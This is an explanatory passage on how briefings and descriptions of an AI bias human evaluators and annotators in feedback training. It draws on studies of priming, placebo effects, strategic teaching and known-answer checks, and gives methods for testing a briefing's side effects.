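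People can also see what they have been led to expect. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn, 2023), everyone talked to the same conversational AI, but the researchers told some people that its motives were caring, some that they were manipulative, and others that it had none. People who believed that it cared about them rated it more highly, so here the ratings moved in the same direction as the description. One possible reason for the difference is that people can judge a travel bot's competence during a conversation, but can't determine from a conversation whether an AI cares about them.

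The description can change the conversation too. The researchers told MIT News that people's beliefs about an AI affect how they behave towards it, and that the AI responds to that behaviour. Two evaluators with different briefings may therefore be rating different conversations, so correcting their scores afterwards wouldn't remove the effect.

Ratings out of five are probably more vulnerable to this bias than comparisons. If a description makes an evaluator stricter, they may be stricter with both of a chatbot's replies and still choose the better one. This protection fails if the evaluator is comparing two chatbots and knows which one is supposed to be the expert.

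#### A negative description may not cancel a positive belief

Describing an AI's weaknesses may not prevent inflated expectations. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), researchers told people that an AI would help them with a task and that they should expect it to perform poorly. Although there was no AI, people did better and responded faster when they believed one was helping them. The negative description didn't remove this placebo effect.

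The result also affects experiments on assistance tools. If people work better merely because they think they have help, comparing a tool with no tool will overstate the tool's benefit. Adding a third group with a fake tool would show how much of the gain comes from that belief.

When a negative description of an AI makes people more sceptical, they may miss fewer of its mistakes but wrongly change more of its correct answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had suggested. Those with a low opinion of AI changed more labels that were already correct, while those with a high opinion missed more that were wrong. The sceptics were more accurate overall. Nobody had been briefed, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways, and over half of the annotators never answered the questions about attitudes. But if a briefing can make everyone equally sceptical,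 it will also give them all the same tendency to overcorrect.

#### Telling players that an AI is superhuman

A description can change people's ratings even if it is accurate and relevant. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, had 32 people play the strategy game StarCraft II, some of them against an AI with superhuman skill. The researchers told some players about this skill and not others. The players then rated the AI from 1 to 5:

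| Players | Fairness, not told → told | Trust, not told → told |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3.50 → 2.20 | 3.50 → 4.80 |
| Intermediate | 4.25 → 2.67 | 3.75 → 3.00 |
| Expert | 3.75 → 3.00 | 3.25 → 4.60 |

Players at every skill level rated the AI less fair when they knew it was superhuman, but novices and experts also trusted it more. With 32 people across three skill levels and three conditions, each average comes from only a handful of players, so any of these differences could be due to chance. The lower fairness ratings may not reflect bias, since players who know that an opponent can act faster than any human have a good reason to call the match unfair.

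Chua and colleagues also had Google's Gemini simulate players. The simulated experts' fairness ratings rose from 1.55 to 3.45 with disclosure, although another passage in the paper describes a fall. The simulated players overstated the AI's toxicity compared with the human players. Developers could test a briefing cheaply on simulated evaluators, but here the results would have given them the wrong idea of how people react.

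The same words may also affect people differently depending on what they already know. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports hints from a case study that people familiar with computing perceived an AI's explanations differently from people who weren't, particularly in how confident they felt and how understandable they found them. The paper leaves this as a question for further research. If the difference is real, a briefing that works for a developer's own engineers may not work for nurses.

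### Copying the examples

Practice with examples is the best-supported way to teach evaluators, but they may learn more from an example than its author intended. Suppose all five sample answers in an instruction guide use bullet points. The author chose them for their accuracy, but evaluators may conclude that good answers have bullet points. If they do, the reward model will learn this too, and high agreement between evaluators will hide the problem.

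Researchers often pay online workers to write the material for datasets that test how well language models understand text. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) argues that repetitive patterns in this material start in the instructions that the datasets' creators wrote. Researchers had mostly attributed these biases to the workers' own habits.

That work concerns people who write material, as evaluators do when they write prompts, model answers or scoring guides. The effect may be weaker when evaluators only choose between two finished replies, because they can't copy an example. The example can still influence what they look for. An evaluator whose guide includes three critiques about wrong dates may check every date in a reply and overlook a faulty argument.

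Some researchers have responded to these biases by giving question writers as little information as possible, to leave more to their imagination. This makes sense for people inventing questions, but less for people applying a standard. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) lists missing guidelines as a source of bias, because annotators without them rely on something other than what is in the data.

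Better examples are probably a safer remedy than fewer examples. Examples for evaluators could vary everything that doesn't matter, as in the recipe for teaching a robot "angry face". If the lesson is about accuracy, the accurate answers should include long and short ones, friendly and curt ones, and some without bullet points. A polished answer that is wrong would also help. The author still has to notice which features the examples share, which is hard for someone with the same habits as the people who wrote them.

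### Teaching strategically

People who know that someone is learning from them may act differently to be clear. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches a person walk to a destination and must work out whether it may walk on the grass. The robot already knows that the pavement is allowed, and both routes are equally good.

If the grass is allowed, a *literal* person, who only wants to reach the destination, is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A *pedagogic* person, who wants to teach the robot, always takes the grass, because doing so shows that the grass is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both take the pavement.

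Suppose the robot has no idea whether the grass is allowed, and then sees someone on the pavement. If it expects literal behaviour, it should still give the grass a one-in-three chance of being allowed. If it expects teaching, it should rule the grass out, because a teacher would have used it if it were allowed. A robot that expects literal behaviour therefore learns too little from a teacher, while one that expects teaching learns too much from someone who just happened to take the pavement.

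#### Which mistake is worse

Milli and Dragan proved that the second mismatch can never do better than the first. Write $U_{TL}$ for how well the pair does when the person teaches (T) and the robot expects literal behaviour (L), always with the person's letter first. Then

$$U_{TT} \ge U_{TL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LT}$$

The first inequality holds because a robot built to expect teaching is, by definition, the best robot for a person who teaches. The second holds because a person who teaches does at least as well as a literal person when each uses a robot built to expect literal behaviour. The third holds because that robot is the best one for a literal person.

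If the learning system takes feedback literally, as most do, a briefing that leads evaluators to teach it on purpose should do no harm. But this assumes that their teaching helps the particular robot they are training. Evaluators can easily make that assumption false if they misunderstand the learning rule or have been accurately briefed about a different system. The instructions about silence in the Pac-Man experiment probably had this effect.

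The ranking also suggests that developers who plan to brief evaluators should brief all of them before considering a learner designed for strategic feedback. Otherwise, the learner will infer meanings from ordinary answers that unbriefed evaluators did not intend.

#### What people did when they tried to teach

Milli and Dragan then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or deducted two points, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some people played only for points. Others knew that another person would learn the rules by watching them, and that they would earn a bonus based on that person's score. These teachers often visited several safe colours and walked over them repeatedly.

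As the theory predicts, a robot that expected teaching did worst with people who were just playing. But even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the literal robot. One reason is that people taught inconsistently. Only 70% of them fitted the mathematical model of a teacher better than that of an ordinary player. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

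Giving the robot a more accurate model of people's behaviour didn't help. A model can predict most of what people do and still be wrong about the few actions that distinguish one set of rules from another, which are the ones the robot needs to interpret. Milli and Dragan suggest that simple robots may be better because people can teach them more easily. But the participants were teaching another person and might have taught a robot differently.

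#### A learner that allows for both

In *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2019), Peltola, Çelikok and colleagues are more optimistic about learners that model their teachers. Their program tries to find a target word by asking whether other words are relevant to it. A literal teacher says whether each word is relevant. A strategic teacher also considers which word the program will ask about next, and may say yes to an irrelevant word to steer the program toward the target.

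In simulations, strategic answers helped even a program that took them literally, and helped more if the program expected them. A program that expected strategy did much worse with literal answers, just as Milli and Dragan's ranking implies. Peltola and colleagues therefore built a program that estimates how strategic its teacher is. If $p_{\text{lit}}$ and $p_{\text{str}}$ are the probabilities that a literal and a strategic teacher would give the answer $y$, the program uses

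$$p(y) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{lit}}(y) + \alpha\,p_{\text{str}}(y)$$

and learns the weight $\alpha$ from the answers. In the simulations, this program did about as well with either kind of teacher as one designed for that kind. Ten students and researchers then tried it, each with 20 target words, and it found relevant words faster than the literal program did. The difference was statistically significant after 12 questions.

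This study is small and its task is simple. The program also has to calculate what a strategic teacher would do next, which is feasible when it asks yes-or-no questions about 20 words but much harder for a chatbot whose training combines clicks that thousands of people made long before. A single evaluator can hardly predict what their own click will change, so any strategy they adopt is probably guesswork.

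Strategic answers, like choices made under a taught preference rule, also make the data harder to reuse. A "yes" that steered Peltola and colleagues' program towards its target may be a false statement about the word. Telling evaluators to answer each question truthfully, even if another answer seems more helpful to the AI, would prevent this but make their feedback somewhat less efficient.

### Checking a briefing for side effects

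Developers can test a briefing by giving it to some evaluators and not others. They should assign evaluators at random, since people who choose to read a briefing may differ from those who don't. They should also keep some evaluators unbriefed throughout, because the ultimatum-game players didn't go back to normal when their briefing no longer applied.

Evaluators who get no briefing are biased too. In Khadpe and colleagues' study, people who read no description of the chatbot expected about as much of it as people who read that it was like a professional. Comparing briefed and unbriefed groups shows what the briefing changed, but not which group is right. Developers may also have to tell everyone something, because privacy rules increasingly require them to disclose that people's data will train an AI. They can still vary what they say about how the AI learns.

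#### Items with known answers

To find out which group is right, developers can mix in items with known answers. These have to include cases where the AI did nothing wrong. Suppose a briefing warns evaluators that chatbots invent citations. The figures below are made up, but the pattern is easy to produce:

| | No briefing | Briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citations that evaluators catch | 50% | 80% |
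| Real citations that evaluators wrongly reject | 5% | 20% |
| Mistakes per 1,000 citations, if 10% are invented | 95 | 200 |
| Mistakes per 1,000 citations, if 50% are invented | 275 | 200 |

The briefing more than doubles the number of mistakes in real work where one citation in ten is invented, even though it would look very successful in a test that contained only invented citations. It could still be worthwhile if approving an invented citation is much worse than rejecting a real one, but the developers should make that choice knowingly. A warning that helps with an unreliable model may do harm with a better one, so they would also have to repeat the test as the chatbot improves.

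Developers should check both how many mistakes the briefed evaluators make and whether they now make them on the same items, because shared errors are worse than scattered ones.

#### Several versions of the briefing

Developers can reduce shared errors by writing several versions of a briefing, with the same facts but different wording and examples, and assigning them to evaluators at random. If one version out of three misleads people about some item, two thirds of the evaluators won't have seen it, and a majority vote can still be right. Differences between the groups' ratings also show which wording affects the ratings. Using several versions doesn't protect against a mistake in all of them, such as a false belief the developers hold about their own model. The *Dataset Definition Standard* recommends having experts in the field validate the instructions and checking a sample of the finished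 labels, which might catch some of those mistakes.

#### Recording who was told what

Developers can make these comparisons afterwards only if they record, with each judgement, which briefing the evaluator had received and when. Treiman and colleagues' last study suggests also recording whether the evaluator opened the briefing. These records let developers remove the judgements that a faulty briefing affected.

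*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session distort their labels, and that the distortion carries over into the reward model and the trained system. A long or difficult briefing could cause such a change by tiring raters before they start, so teams that brief raters may want to record working conditions too.

These records help with every route, but known answers help only on questions of fact. Questions such as whether a person should accept $2 out of $10, or how warm a chatbot should be, have no answer key. For these, developers can measure how far a briefing moves people's answers and ask the evaluators whether they stand by the change. The developers then have to decide whether they wanted the opinion of people who know they are shaping an AI or of people who don't.
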